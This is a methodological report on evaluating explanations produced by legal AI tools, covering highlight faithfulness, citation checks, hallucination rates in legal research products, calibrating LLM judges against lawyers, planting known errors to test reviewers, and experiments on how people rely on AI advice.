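Another difficulty is that the classifier gets nearly a quarter of cases wrong, with an F1 score of 0.77 on a balanced collection. Both methods explain the model's prediction, even when the Court decided otherwise. All ten reviewed cases were violations. If the model predicted "no violation" in one of them, a faithful highlight would show facts that favour the government. Expert B would correctly say that these facts do not support a violation, and the highlight would count as a failure. An evaluator should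 therefore ask whether the passages support the outcome the model predicted.

With only ten cases, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 40 to 89 per cent for MaRC and from 60 to 98 per cent for ISR. It is more informative to compare the sources case by case:

- Expert B preferred Expert A's passages to ISR's in seven cases and never the reverse. If the two were equally good, a result this one-sided would have a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁷, or about 0.016.
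- Expert A's passages also beat MaRC's in five cases and never lost. The probability is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06.
- MaRC beat ISR in two cases and never lost. The probability is 0.5, so there is no real evidence that lawyers would prefer MaRC.

The ten cases may not be typical either. MaRC produced more passages than ISR in these cases (168 against 108), but it averaged fewer per case (29 against 45) across the larger set for which the researchers report totals.

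All these comparisons depend on the verdicts of one person, Expert B. The four experts who wrote the guidelines agreed on the categories in a pilot, but that doesn't show that a second reviewer would have reached the same 30 verdicts. Expert B could also tell the machine passages from the human ones by their formatting, which may have made the verdicts on the machine passages harsher. However, better formatting would not have improved the verdicts on "the city" or "on 28".

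### A control that would separate the two readings

An evaluator could expand each fragment to its full sentence, restore capitals and punctuation, and ask experts again. In *Vassallo*, one of ISR's fragments ends with "cancelled". According to the full sentence, the Constitutional Court cancelled the latest return proceedings in February 2020, partly because nobody had properly evaluated the psychological effect on the children. A lawyer could then see that the dispute was still unresolved three years after the father's application.

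Expansion adds text that the method did not select, and some of it will be relevant by chance. The evaluator therefore needs a comparison set of randomly placed fragments, equal in number and length and expanded in the same way. It would also help to cut some of Expert A's passages off mid-sentence and convert them to lower case, to see how often a reviewer rejects good reasons because of their form.

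| Result after expansion | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Experts accept the tool's sentences about as often as Expert A's, and reject most random ones | The method found relevant text but cut it badly |
| Experts reject the tool's sentences about as often as random ones | The model used irrelevant text, or the method failed to find what it used |
| Experts accept most sentences from every source | The cases are too easy, or the passages too long, to test anything |

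The second result would still have two possible explanations. To choose between them, the evaluator has to change the file and rerun the model. In *Vassallo*, the evaluator could rewrite the facts so that the children return within six weeks. If the predicted probability of a violation hardly changes, the model is probably not using the delay, whichever passages are highlighted.

The evaluator should also measure sufficiency and comprehensiveness again for the expanded text, since the original scores apply only to the fragments. Different experts should judge the fragmented and expanded versions of a case, so that nobody reads the fragments after the full sentences.

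### Snippets in document review

Lawyers also review highlighted text for the much simpler purpose of seeing why software predicts that a document is "responsive." Companies in American lawsuits and investigations must search their files for responsive documents, which are those that fall within a request from the other side or a regulator.

*Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review* (Chhatwal, Keeling and colleagues, 2019) used 688,294 documents from a finished case. Attorneys had coded 41,739 of them as responsive and recorded a reason for each, usually by highlighting a passage. The researchers kept 23,791 documents whose highlights were between 10 and 250 words long and easy to locate. They split each document into overlapping snippets of 50, 100 or 200 words, scored every snippet with the model that had classified the documents, and checked whether the highest-scoring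 snippets overlapped the attorney's highlight.

In *A Framework for Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review*, Mahoney, Gronvall and colleagues (2019) repeated the test on the same data with a stricter rule that required an overlap of roughly half the passage.

| Snippets shown | Match with any overlap | Match under the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Best 50-word snippet | 44% | 35% |
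| Best five 50-word snippets | 75% | 69% |
| Best 200-word snippet | 60% | 54% |
| Best five 200-word snippets | 89% | 88% |

The result in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because the lawyer would be reading most of the document anyway. Five overlapping 200-word snippets cover 600 to 1,000 words, and the average document had only 970.

These snippets avoid the worst problem of the human-rights study because they are continuous blocks of text. The question is also narrower, since one relevant passage makes a document responsive whatever else it contains. A human rights violation usually depends on several facts together, and a fact elsewhere in the file may justify what the state did. A lawyer can therefore confirm from a good snippet that an email is responsive, but could rarely conclude from 50 words that a state had violated the Convention.

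Snippets can also reveal a document that the model has missed. Mahoney and colleagues trained a model to find emails about manatee protection in the public correspondence of Jeb Bush, a former governor of Florida. One email chain scored 34.82, below the cut-off of 50. But a snippet containing an objection to speedboat races in manatee habitat scored 86.95 on its own, and the rest of the chain scored 2.92. A long exchange about administrative matters had lowered the chain's overall score. The researchers read the whole chain and confirmed that it was responsive.

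Attorneys did not judge the machine's snippets in either study. Both studies measured overlap with the attorneys' existing highlights, which counts equally good alternatives as misses. Both teams included staff of Ankura, a consultancy that built a document review platform and used it in client matters. Mahoney and colleagues say that for at least a third of the responsive documents, lawyers would need to read only a 50-word snippet. That is plausible, but testing it requires a trial in which lawyers decide from the snippets alone and the sample includes documents that are not responsive.

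Such a trial should count the two kinds of error separately. A lawyer who finds a responsive sentence in a snippet can stop reading, but one who finds none still has to open the document, because even under the looser rule the best 50-word snippet missed the attorney's highlight in 56 per cent of responsive documents.

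## Expert review of written explanations and its automated substitutes

A written explanation contains factual claims, citations of law and a conclusion, and any one of these can be wrong while the others are correct. A lawyer should therefore check each claim separately. This takes longer than giving the whole explanation a single mark, but it lets other people verify the lawyer's assessment.

### Six checks on one explanation

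Suppose a language model predicts "violation" in the detention case and gives the reasons below. The explanation is invented, including the judgments and the two states in it.

1. The applicant spent three years in pre-trial detention, which the courts extended eleven times in almost identical words.
2. The courts also ignored his heart condition.
3. Article 5(3) requires relevant and sufficient reasons for continued detention (*Arden v. Norland*, 2012).
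4. Detention for more than two years always breaches that article (*Brandt v. Norland*, 2009; *Corvin v. Estmark*, 2016).
5. A court must hold an oral hearing before each extension, and no hearings took place here (*Desmet v. Estmark*, 2005).
6. There has therefore been a violation.

A lawyer with the file and a case-law database can put this text through six checks.

| Check | What the lawyer does | What the lawyer finds |
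|---|---|---|
| Are the facts those of the case? | Looks for each stated fact in the file | The file contains nothing about a heart condition |
| Does each authority exist? | Looks up each judgment | *Corvin* does not exist |
| Does it support the claim? | Reads the relevant passage | *Brandt* requires especially strong reasons after two years, but sets no absolute limit |
| Does it apply here? | Checks the jurisdiction, the type of case and later judgments | The Court dropped the hearing requirement in 2019 |
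| Does the conclusion follow? | Crosses out everything that failed and rereads the rest | The explanation never connects the identical orders to the legal test |
| Is a decisive counter-argument missing? | Reads the file as the government's lawyer would | Each order adopted a prosecutor's submission that gave individual reasons |

Only sentences 1 and 3 pass the first four checks. They could support finding a violation, but the explanation should have added that the repeated wording suggests the courts never examined the applicant's own situation. This gap alone would make the explanation "incomplete", because a lawyer could supply the missing step from the file. The predicted outcome may still be right, but sentence 4 makes the explanation "unsound" because anyone who believes that sentence needs no other argument to find a violation.

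*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that citing a real authority does not make a legal claim reliable. Besides addressing the right subject, the authority must support the claim for the relevant jurisdiction, date, court and stage of proceedings. The reviewer must also consider the status of the source.

Checking for missing counter-arguments is the easiest check to do badly, because nothing in the text prompts the reviewer to look for them. It helps if the lawyer reads the file first and notes the main points on each side. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) takes a similar approach to summaries of depositions, which are records of sworn testimony taken out of court. Its method checks facts individually and shows reviewers both unsupported claims and omissions.

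Real systems produce similar errors. Nigam, Patnaik and colleagues (2025) describe *NyayaRAG*, which gives a language model an Indian case along with statutes and earlier judgments. In a dispute over family property, one version of the system started discussing whether candidates on a 1987 selection list had a right to be appointed, an issue that apparently came from another case. Another version gave the decision "Rejected" and then explained why the appeal "is accepted".

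### Correct answers and properly sourced answers

A legal answer can be right even though its citation is wrong. In *Hallucination-Free?*, a test of commercial legal research tools, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) therefore separate whether an answer is true (correctness) from whether its cited sources support it (groundedness). They count an answer as a hallucination if it contains false information or wrongly claims that a source supports a point, and as incomplete if it lacks proper citations. If the model in the detention example had cited *Corvin* for the rule in sentence 3, the rule would be correct but the sentence would still be a hallucination.

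The researchers put more than 200 questions to the tools and checked the answers by hand. The tools hallucinated in 17 to 33 per cent of cases, although their makers had advertised that they avoided or eliminated hallucinations. Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65 per cent of the questions accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate 42 per cent of the time and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other legal tools. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60 per cent of the questions. The researchers designed the questions to expose weaknesses, so these rates may be higher than in everyday use.

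A quick look at the citation would miss some of the errors. In one example, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. *Casey* is a real case and did set out that test, so a lawyer who checked only those two facts would have approved the answer.

More recent figures suggest these checks are still needed. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models, which found that the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1 hallucinated citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. The paper also cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. These counts don't measure an error rate, because they also rise when more people use AI or courts look harder for mistakes.

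### Software that checks citations

Whether a cited authority exists is the easiest thing to check automatically, but the result depends on the database. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) compares citations with a graph of known legal provisions, and argues that the graph's coverage determines the hallucination rate that researchers report. Suppose a tool produces 200 citations, ten of them invented, and the database lacks 19 of the 190 real ones. An automated check will fail to find 29 citations and report an error rate of 14.5 per cent, when the true rate is 5 per cent. A person should therefore look elsewhere for any citation that the check does not find.

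Language models can also check whether a source supports a claim. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested five models on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with inserted errors. The types of error were based on real court filings. GPT-5, which has since been superseded, did best when it could search for sources over several steps. It found 84.4 per cent of the errors, but its F1 score was only 55.0 per cent.

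These two figures imply that only about 41 per cent of its warnings were right, so a lawyer would investigate roughly three false alarms for every two real errors. That may be acceptable for a brief with a dozen citations, since an invented case can lead to sanctions. However, all five models struggled with subtle errors, which a busy lawyer is also most likely to miss. GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt, so these searches are also expensive to run on every document.

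### What expert ratings measured

In four recent studies, people rated reasons written by language models. Two of the studies present the Indian systems *Vichara* and *NyayaRAG*. The other two are about predicting which statutes apply to a case. Pawar and colleagues tested language models alongside their attention-based model, and Adhikary, Sharma and colleagues (2026) published the Indian dataset *PROSLEX*.

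| Study | Raters | Scale | What the top mark requires | Agreement on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vichara* | Three practising advocates | 1 to 5 on each of three criteria | Clear writing, a strong link to the predicted outcome, usefulness to a practitioner | Fleiss' kappa 0.63 to 0.70 |
| Adhikary and colleagues | Legal experts | 0 to 4 | Reasons that fully support the predicted statute | Not given |
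| Nigam and colleagues | Legal professionals, number not given | 1 to 10 | Accurate facts, relevant law, complete reasoning | Fleiss' kappa 0.28 to 0.51 |
| Pawar and colleagues | The paper's co-authors | 0 to 2 | A satisfactory, clear explanation that uses details of the case | Cohen's kappa 0.31 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters. In its usual form, it treats a 4 and a 5 from different raters as complete disagreement, so it tends to be lower on longer scales.

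In the *Vichara* study, advocates with seven to eight years' experience rated 25 explanations from each of four models, with the case documents in front of them. GPT-4o mini did best, averaging 4.57 for clarity, 4.96 for linking and 4.37 for usefulness. Clarity measures readability, and linking measures how well the facts and reasoning connect to the predicted outcome. The rating instructions do not include checking whether the law is correct or the authorities exist. Sentence 4 of the invented explanation could therefore score very well on linking, since a rule that two years is always too long leads directly from three years' detention to a violation.

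The task was also easier than explaining an undecided case. *Vichara* extracts the court's own findings and the last sentence it classifies as the court's ruling, then passes both to the model that writes the explanation. A high mark for linking may therefore show that the model can summarise a court's reasoning. When the researchers removed the step that extracts individual findings, the average mark for linking fell from 4.96 to 4.10.

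The good kappas also need caution, because the study gives one figure per criterion for all four models together, and the models differed widely in quality. Advocates who agree that one model writes much better than another can reach a high kappa without agreeing on which of the better model's explanations are faulty. The printed standard deviation of 0.21 for GPT-4o mini's linking score can't be right as described. If three advocates' averages have a mean of 4.96 and none exceeds 5, their standard deviation can't be above about 0.07.

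The scale in *PROSLEX* comes closer to measuring legal soundness because it covers whether the reasons support the statute. It doesn't cover whether the stated facts are true or whether the statute is the right one, so an explanation with an invented fact could get full marks. GPT-4 averaged 3.91 out of 4 over 49 explanations, and Llama-3.1-70B had the lowest average, 3.16. But ten of Llama's scores were zeros, including cases where it produced no explanation. If all ten were missing, the explanations it did produce would average 3.97, slightly above GPT-4's, so evaluators should report missing explanations separately from bad ones.

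Some of the published ratings are hard to defend. Section 201 of the Indian Penal Code covers causing evidence of an offence to disappear. Under that section, an explanation about claimants who wanted 12 per cent extra compensation received a 4, while one about someone handing part of a severed head to the accused received a 0. The table may contain a mistake, which a second rater or a written reason for each mark would have helped to catch.

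Nigam and colleagues' scale is the best of the four for judging soundness because it covers factual accuracy and legal relevance. However, they published only a single average for each version of the system, so readers can't tell whether the best version, which scored 5.5 out of 10, lost marks for wrong law or for omissions. Agreement between the experts, measured by kappa, reached 0.49 in only three of the 14 comparisons. It was lowest, at 0.28 and 0.29, for the version with the lowest expert scores, where a reliable verdict was most needed.

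Pawar and colleagues gave explanations a 2 if they were satisfactory, a 1 if they were acceptable but had problems, such as merely paraphrasing the statute, and a 0 if they were incorrect, unacceptable or unclear. A 0 could therefore mean a legal error or just unclear writing. The review did find legal errors. In one case about premium bonds, the model correctly predicted that Article 6 of the European Convention was not relevant, but wrongly explained that the article covers only criminal cases. The article also covers civil rights and obligations.

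They rated only the explanations of correct predictions, which leaves out the cases where bad reasons are most likely. They found four of 150 explanations from GPT-4o mini unacceptable, and seven of 150 from Mistral. The raters gave identical marks 83.7 per cent of the time, but because most marks were 2, much of this agreement could be due to chance, as with the two lawyers who agreed 84 per cent of the time in the earlier kappa example.

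### Why word-overlap scores mislead

Automatic scores take little effort to compute because they only compare the model's text with a reference explanation. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. BLEU counts shared phrases of several lengths.

Suppose the reference reads "The courts gave no relevant and sufficient reasons for the detention." A model writes the same sentence without "no". All ten words of the model's sentence appear in the eleven-word reference, so precision is 1, recall is 10/11 and the ROUGE-1 score is 0.95. Another model writes "Judges repeated a formula instead of explaining why he had to stay in custody." This sentence supports the same conclusion as the reference but shares no words with it, so it scores 0.

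The *Vichara* researchers calculated seven automatic scores on each of two datasets. Qwen2.5-7B came first in ten of the 14 comparisons and Mistral-7B in the other four, but the advocates preferred GPT-4o mini on all three criteria. They gave Qwen an average of 3.29 for linking, the lowest of the four models. Many of the differences in automatic scores were tiny, such as ROUGE-1 scores of 38.70 for Qwen and 38.60 for GPT-4o mini on the larger dataset. The researchers also note that the generated explanations follow a fixed structure that the reference explanations lack, which makes overlap between the two a less reliable measure.

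Adhikary and colleagues report a similar conflict. Llama came second of four models on every automatic score but last with the experts. This evidence is weaker, partly because of the missing explanations. The automatic scores also look wrong, since ROUGE-L is higher than ROUGE-1 for every model. This shouldn't happen if both scores use the same texts and settings, because every word in a shared sequence is also a shared word.

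BERTScore is meant to avoid the problem by comparing numerical representations of words, which lets it recognise synonyms. But near-synonyms can have different legal meanings. Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025) note in *JUDGEBERT* that a bicycle is a "vehicle" under Quebec law but not an "automobile". They asked five law students to rate how well 297 simplified insurance texts kept the legal meaning of the originals. BERTScore's correlation with the students' average ratings was 0.46, the highest of the existing measures they tried. BERTScore was higher than the students' rating for 82 per cent of the test texts, and it never came close to zero for pairs of unrelated legal sentences.

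That study concerned simplification and applied the English version of BERTScore to French text, so the measure might do better elsewhere. The students also disagreed heavily with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10). Still, a measure that rates unrelated sentences as similar because both sound legal is a poor test of legal reasons. Overlap scores can help detect when a new version of a tool writes very different text, but a lawyer has to judge whether the new text is better.

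### Language models as graders

An LLM judge can respond to the meaning of an explanation, so it should detect a missing "no". Nigam and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as a judge with a method called G-Eval. The model received the original document and the generated explanation, and scored the explanation from 1 to 10. Factual accuracy counted for 50 per cent of the score, completeness for 30 per cent and clarity for 20 per cent.

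Across the 14 published pairs of averages, the LLM judge's scores and the experts' scores have a correlation of 0.97. This is encouraging for a developer who wants to know which version of a system writes better explanations on average, but it doesn't show that the LLM judge can assess a single explanation. If the experts score two explanations 3 and 7 and the LLM judge scores them 7 and 3, both averages are 5, even though they disagree about which explanation is good. In the trial on highlighted passages, which did compare individual verdicts, small LLM judges agreed poorly with the expert.

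The LLM judge's average scores were also about 1.1 points lower than the experts', so a pass mark chosen for one would not suit the other. The model was instructed to return only a number, so a lawyer who disagrees with a score of 4 can't find out which fact or rule caused it.

A different problem arises when other models write the reference explanations. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find and explain flaws inserted into contracts. An LLM judge scored each explanation from 0 to 5 for accuracy, completeness, clarity and legal reasoning. Language models had generated both the flaws and the reference explanations. One legal expert confirmed that the categories of flaw were realistic, and three specialists in language technology checked a sample of the flaws.

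Those three specialists agreed closely on whether the inserted flaws were real contradictions (kappas of 0.97 to 0.99), but this is weak evidence that a lawyer would agree with a score for legal reasoning. The researchers also used Gemini 2.5 Flash both as a judge and as one of the models under test. An LLM judge may favour text that resembles its own, so an evaluator should choose a judge from a different model family than the tool being tested.

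### Do rubrics written by experts help?

A general instruction to score "legal reasoning" leaves the LLM judge to decide what good reasoning in the case would be. A rubric written by a lawyer lists the points in advance. For the detention case, it might look like this:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Identifies the near-identical wording of the eleven orders | +2 |
| Explains why that wording suggests a lack of individual reasons | +3 |
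| Addresses the prosecutor's submissions that the orders adopted | +3 |
| States a fact that is not in the file | −3 |
| Relies on an authority that does not exist or does not support the claim | −5 |

The lawyer then uses their knowledge to write the questions, and anyone can check the answer to each item. But a rubric, like a single set of marked paragraphs, can miss a sufficient argument. An explanation based on the prosecutor's inactivity would earn none of the positive points. The rubric therefore needs an item for other sufficient arguments, and a lawyer should decide whether that item applies. The evaluator should also treat the last item as an automatic failure, so that a good score elsewhere can't make up for an invented judgment.

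Detailed instructions don't guarantee that human reviewers will agree. In the *JUDGEBERT* study, law students first placed each text in one of three broad bands, from accurate to completely wrong, then subtracted a point for every error of four defined types. Three students tended to give high marks, while the other two put texts in the lowest band much more often. Much of the disagreement probably came from the general impression they used to choose a band, which the later deductions could not correct. A rubric should therefore start with specific questions and derive the overall verdict from the answers.

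More guidance doesn't always help LLM judges either. In the trial on highlighted passages, the expert's example verdicts did not help the best models. An evaluator can test a rubric by running the same LLM judge with and without it on explanations that lawyers have already rated. If the judge's agreement with the lawyers doesn't improve on cases the rubric's author hadn't seen, the rubric isn't worth the extra work.

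### Calibrating an LLM judge

Calibration means measuring how often the LLM judge makes each kind of mistake, then using those error rates to decide which explanations a lawyer must read. An evaluator can do this in five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the tool's real explanations. Have two lawyers apply the six checks separately, then resolve oversights and record any real disagreements.
2. Use about a third of the sample to write the instructions and rubric. Keep the rest hidden until both are final.
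3. Run the LLM judge on the hidden part several times, and compare its answers with the lawyers' answers for each check.
4. Count missed defects and false alarms separately, and compare the LLM judge's agreement with the agreement between the two lawyers.
5. Choose a rule for sending explanations to a lawyer, and decide in advance what would make you stop using the LLM judge.

The sample should not contain many easy cases. When Beauchemin and colleagues added identical and unrelated pairs of sentences to their test, BERTScore's correlation with the target scores rose from 0.46 to 0.94, although the measure had not changed. An LLM judge's results can be inflated in the same way if half of its test consists of perfect answers and nonsense. The evaluator should prepare a separate set of hard cases, such as sound reasons in awkward prose and fluent reasons with one wrong rule. These show whether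 style affects the LLM judge's scores, but they should not count towards the error rates for ordinary use.

Suppose the hidden part contains 200 explanations, of which the lawyers found 40 unsound. The numbers are invented.

| | LLM judge flags it | LLM judge passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers find it unsound | 32 | 8 |
| Lawyers find it sound | 24 | 136 |

The LLM judge detects 80 per cent of the unsound explanations and wrongly flags 15 per cent of the sound ones. These figures are more useful than its 84 per cent agreement with the lawyers (kappa 0.57), because a program that passed every explanation would agree with them 80 per cent of the time.

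If the tool then produces 1,000 similar explanations, about 200 will be unsound. The LLM judge will flag 160 of those and 120 sound ones, so lawyers will read 280 explanations instead of 1,000. The other 720 will include about 40 unsound ones, or 5.6 per cent. This estimate is rough because it depends on only 40 unsound explanations in the test. The 95 per cent Wilson interval for the detection rate runs from 65 to 90 per cent, so the number of missed explanations could plausibly be from about 20 to 70.

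The same figures can correct the LLM judge's overall results. The share it flags is not the share that is unsound, but the evaluator can estimate the latter:

Unsound share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If the LLM judge flags 34.5 per cent of next month's explanations, the estimate is (0.345 − 0.15) / (0.80 − 0.15) = 0.30. The formula works only if the two error rates stay the same, which is doubtful if the tool moves from detention cases to property cases.

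Lawyers should therefore also read a random sample of the explanations that the LLM judge passed. In a sample of 60, they would expect about three to be unsound. If they find ten, the LLM judge is missing far more than the calibration suggested, and the evaluator should stop relying on it until they know why. The evaluator should repeat the calibration whenever the tool, the LLM judge or the relevant law changes.

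A lawyer should review an explanation, whatever the LLM judge's score, if the database can't find one of its citations, if repeated runs give different verdicts, if the calibration sample lacks cases of that type, or if someone will rely on the explanation in a real decision. A developer comparing two versions of a tool may be able to tolerate a 5.6 per cent failure rate, but a detained applicant needs to know whether the reasons in his own case are sound.

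## Testing whether experts notice a wrong explanation

Calibrating an LLM judge against lawyers assumes that the lawyers' verdicts are right, but lawyers miss errors too. When a tool's explanations are good, a lawyer who approves everything gets the same results as a careful one. A lawyer's approval is therefore weak evidence until that lawyer has rejected explanations the evaluator knows to be wrong.

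Courts can order a review, but they rarely know how many errors it will catch. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) analysed the New York court system's rules and guidelines on AI. They require careful, independent review of AI-assisted filings, but they also call for evidence, such as error rates, that does not exist.

### Planting known errors

To test whether experts notice a wrong explanation, an evaluator takes explanations that specialists have checked and found sound, then introduces one error into some of them. In the detention case, the evaluator could change the number of extension orders from eleven to seven, cite a judgment the Court no longer follows, or delete the sentence that deals with the prosecutor's submissions. Reviewers see altered and unaltered explanations in random order and don't know how many contain errors. No reviewer should see both versions of the same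 explanation, because comparing them would reveal the error.

The errors planted in test explanations should resemble the tool's real failures. The evaluator should count each type separately, because a lawyer who catches every invented judgment may still miss every omission. Reviewers also have to say what is wrong, because a lawyer could reject an explanation for a clumsy sentence without noticing that it relies on a repealed statute.

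This test covers only errors that a lawyer can find by reading. It can't show whether an explanation is faithful. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that unfaithful explanations may give people unjustified confidence in a model.

In an invented example, a lawyer reviews 40 explanations and flags 6 of the 10 with planted errors and 3 of the 30 sound ones. The tool then produces 1,000 explanations, of which 5 per cent are wrong. If the lawyer's two rates stay the same, these are the results:

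| | Lawyer flags it | Lawyer approves it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong explanations | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Sound explanations | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Only 30 of the 125 flags (24 per cent) mark real errors, compared with 6 of the 9 flags in the test. The share fell because wrong explanations made up a quarter of the test but only a twentieth of the tool's output, not because the lawyer got worse.

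The lawyer approves 875 explanations, of which 20 are wrong, so approval reduces the risk of error from 5 per cent to 2.3 per cent. If the lawyer had flagged only one of the ten planted errors, which is the rate at which they flagged sound explanations, the risk would have stayed at 5 per cent.

Ten planted errors give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. Its 95 per cent Wilson interval runs from 31 to 83 per cent, and the interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 3 to 26 per cent. Among the 1,000 explanations, the lawyer might catch 16 to 42 errors and raise 33 to 243 false alarms. With 50 planted errors and the same 60 per cent detection rate, the interval for the detection rate would narrow to 46 to 72 per cent.

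Lawyers may also look harder when they know they are being tested. If they agree in advance, the evaluator can plant a few errors in their ordinary work, but must remove them before anyone relies on the file. *Who Checks the Citations?* tests language models on excerpts from legal briefs with inserted errors, and an evaluator could give the same excerpts to lawyers.

### Predicting the model's output from the explanation

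In forward simulation, a lawyer predicts the model's output from the case and the explanation. Lawyers can often predict the output from the facts alone, because models and courts agree on easy cases. A control group should therefore predict the same outputs without seeing the explanations. If lawyers predict 32 of 40 outputs correctly without explanations and 34 with them, the explanations have added little. The sample should include cases the model gets wrong, where a lawyer relying on legal knowledge alone would predict the wrong output.

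The explanation must not give away the answer either, because a text that ends "There has therefore been a violation" makes the task trivial. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Policy to Language*, avoided this by hiding the decision from the language model that wrote the explanation. They rewarded that model according to how well other language models, standing in for human readers, could infer the decision from its explanation. Part of the reward depended on how much each new sentence raised the probability of the actual decision.

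The tests used a computer game and exam questions, but a similar procedure would work with lawyers. An evaluator could reveal an explanation one sentence at a time and ask the lawyer to estimate the probability of "violation" after each. If the estimate jumps from 50 to 90 per cent at a sentence that cites an invented judgment, that sentence has persuaded the lawyer, and the explanation is dangerous even if the rest is sound.

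A correct prediction for one case doesn't show that the explanation is faithful. If the model relied on the prison's name but the explanation cites the identical orders, the lawyer will predict "violation" and be right. The evaluator should change the file so that the applicant is in the same prison but the courts gave careful, individual reasons. A lawyer who trusts the explanation will now wrongly predict "no violation", because the model still outputs "violation", and this error shows that the explanation is unfaithful.

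Bansal, Wu and colleagues warn in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that tasks like guessing a model's output can mislead researchers about whether explanations improve people's decisions. A lawyer may be able to predict a model's output exactly and still not know when to overrule it, so researchers can only tell whether explanations help by comparing the decisions people actually make.

### Comparing decisions with and without explanations

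Such a comparison needs at least three groups. The first works without AI, the second sees the tool's prediction and its confidence, and the third also sees the explanation. Without the second group, the evaluator would credit the explanation with any benefit that came from the prediction.

Bansal and colleagues used this design in an older experiment. They recruited 1,626 online workers to classify beer or book reviews, or to answer 20 questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which tests logical reasoning and requires no legal knowledge. The AI answered 65 per cent of the LSAT questions correctly, close to the 67 per cent that people working alone got right in a pilot.

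No program could write reasonable explanations for the LSAT answers, so one of the researchers prepared them. The researcher took explanations of correct answers from a test-preparation book and wrote arguments for the incorrect answers in the same style and at similar length. Participants in the explanation groups therefore read, in effect, a planted wrong explanation whenever the AI recommended a wrong answer.

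On the LSAT, participants who saw the AI's prediction and confidence were about 20 per cent more accurate than those who worked alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further. On the LSAT and the beer reviews, explaining the AI's preferred answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong, possibly because most of its mistakes were easy for people to spot. Participants in the review tasks learned after each answer whether they had been right, and all participants earned bonuses for accuracy, so lack of motivation does not obviously explain the results.

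An overall average can hide these opposite effects. Suppose explanations raise people's accuracy by 1 percentage point when the AI is right and lower it by 5 points when it is wrong. If the AI is right 84 per cent of the time, the overall change is 0.84 × 1 − 0.16 × 5 = 0.04 points. The explanations would seem harmless even though they make people worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

Participants' opinions of the AI's help were also a poor guide to their accuracy. On the LSAT, 63 per cent rated the help useful when the AI explained its best answer (and its second choice, if it was unsure), compared with 45 per cent when it showed only its confidence. But the two groups were about equally accurate.

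*Scalable and explainable legal prediction* (Branting, Pfeifer and colleagues, 2021) reports another earlier experiment, this one directly about legal outcomes, that used attention weights to highlight important case text. The highlights did not demonstrably improve the speed or accuracy of 61 participants' decisions. With so few participants, a small benefit could have gone undetected.

#### Newer experiments with students and judges

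More recent experiments mostly test access to AI rather than explanations, but some show how people respond to AI text they should question. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes a randomised study of about 100 law students. Midwest Frontier AI dates the paper to April 2026 and notes that it compared students who used AI from the start with those who used it only as a final editor. Students who used AI to synthesise legal materials improved their work by 50 to 70 per cent. At the end, everyone revised a memo with AI. Weaker drafts often improved, but some stronger ones got worse.

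Some good writers may therefore have accepted changes they should have rejected. But luck in grading could also explain part of the pattern, because the highest-graded drafts would tend to get lower grades the second time even if the revision changed nothing important. A control group that revised without AI would help separate the two effects.

An experiment can also use each participant as their own control. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* describes a trial in which 127 law students each completed two assignments without AI, two with OpenAI's o1 model and two with Vincent AI, a legal tool. Lawyers graded the work without knowing which assignments had been done with which tool, or without AI. A trial of explanations could use the same design, but reviewers might carry habits from one condition into the next. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with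 Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models how strongly judges respond to predictions as depending partly on the experiment's design. The evaluator should therefore randomise the order of the conditions and check whether it affects the results.

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), the largest study, randomly assigned 1,559 working trial judges in Pakistan to one of three groups. One group received an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training on how to use it, another received the assistant and general training on law and technology, and the third received only the general training. A district with median exposure to judges who had the assistant and training on how to use it resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, 6.3 per cent above the average. Appeals fell slightly, which is encouraging, but the study did not test whether judges noticed wrong AI answers. Appeals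 can't fully replace such a test because the parties miss errors too.

#### Why agreement is a poor measure of reliance

Some studies measure reliance by how often people agree with the AI. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, uses this rate to measure automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much. But the rate also includes people who follow good advice for good reasons.

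Agreement may not mean that the advice had any effect. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, covers a study in which judges followed the recommendations of a pretrial risk tool, the Public Safety Assessment, 70 per cent of the time. They might have made many of the same decisions without it. Preliminary results from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, showed that the tool had little impact on judges' decisions.

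Overruling the tool isn't necessarily a mistake either. The same review describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations, perhaps because they were better at identifying relevant information the algorithm lacked. An evaluator should therefore report how often reviewers accept right recommendations and how often they accept wrong ones. A useful explanation should widen the gap between the two rates.

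### What distorts a review, and what to do about it

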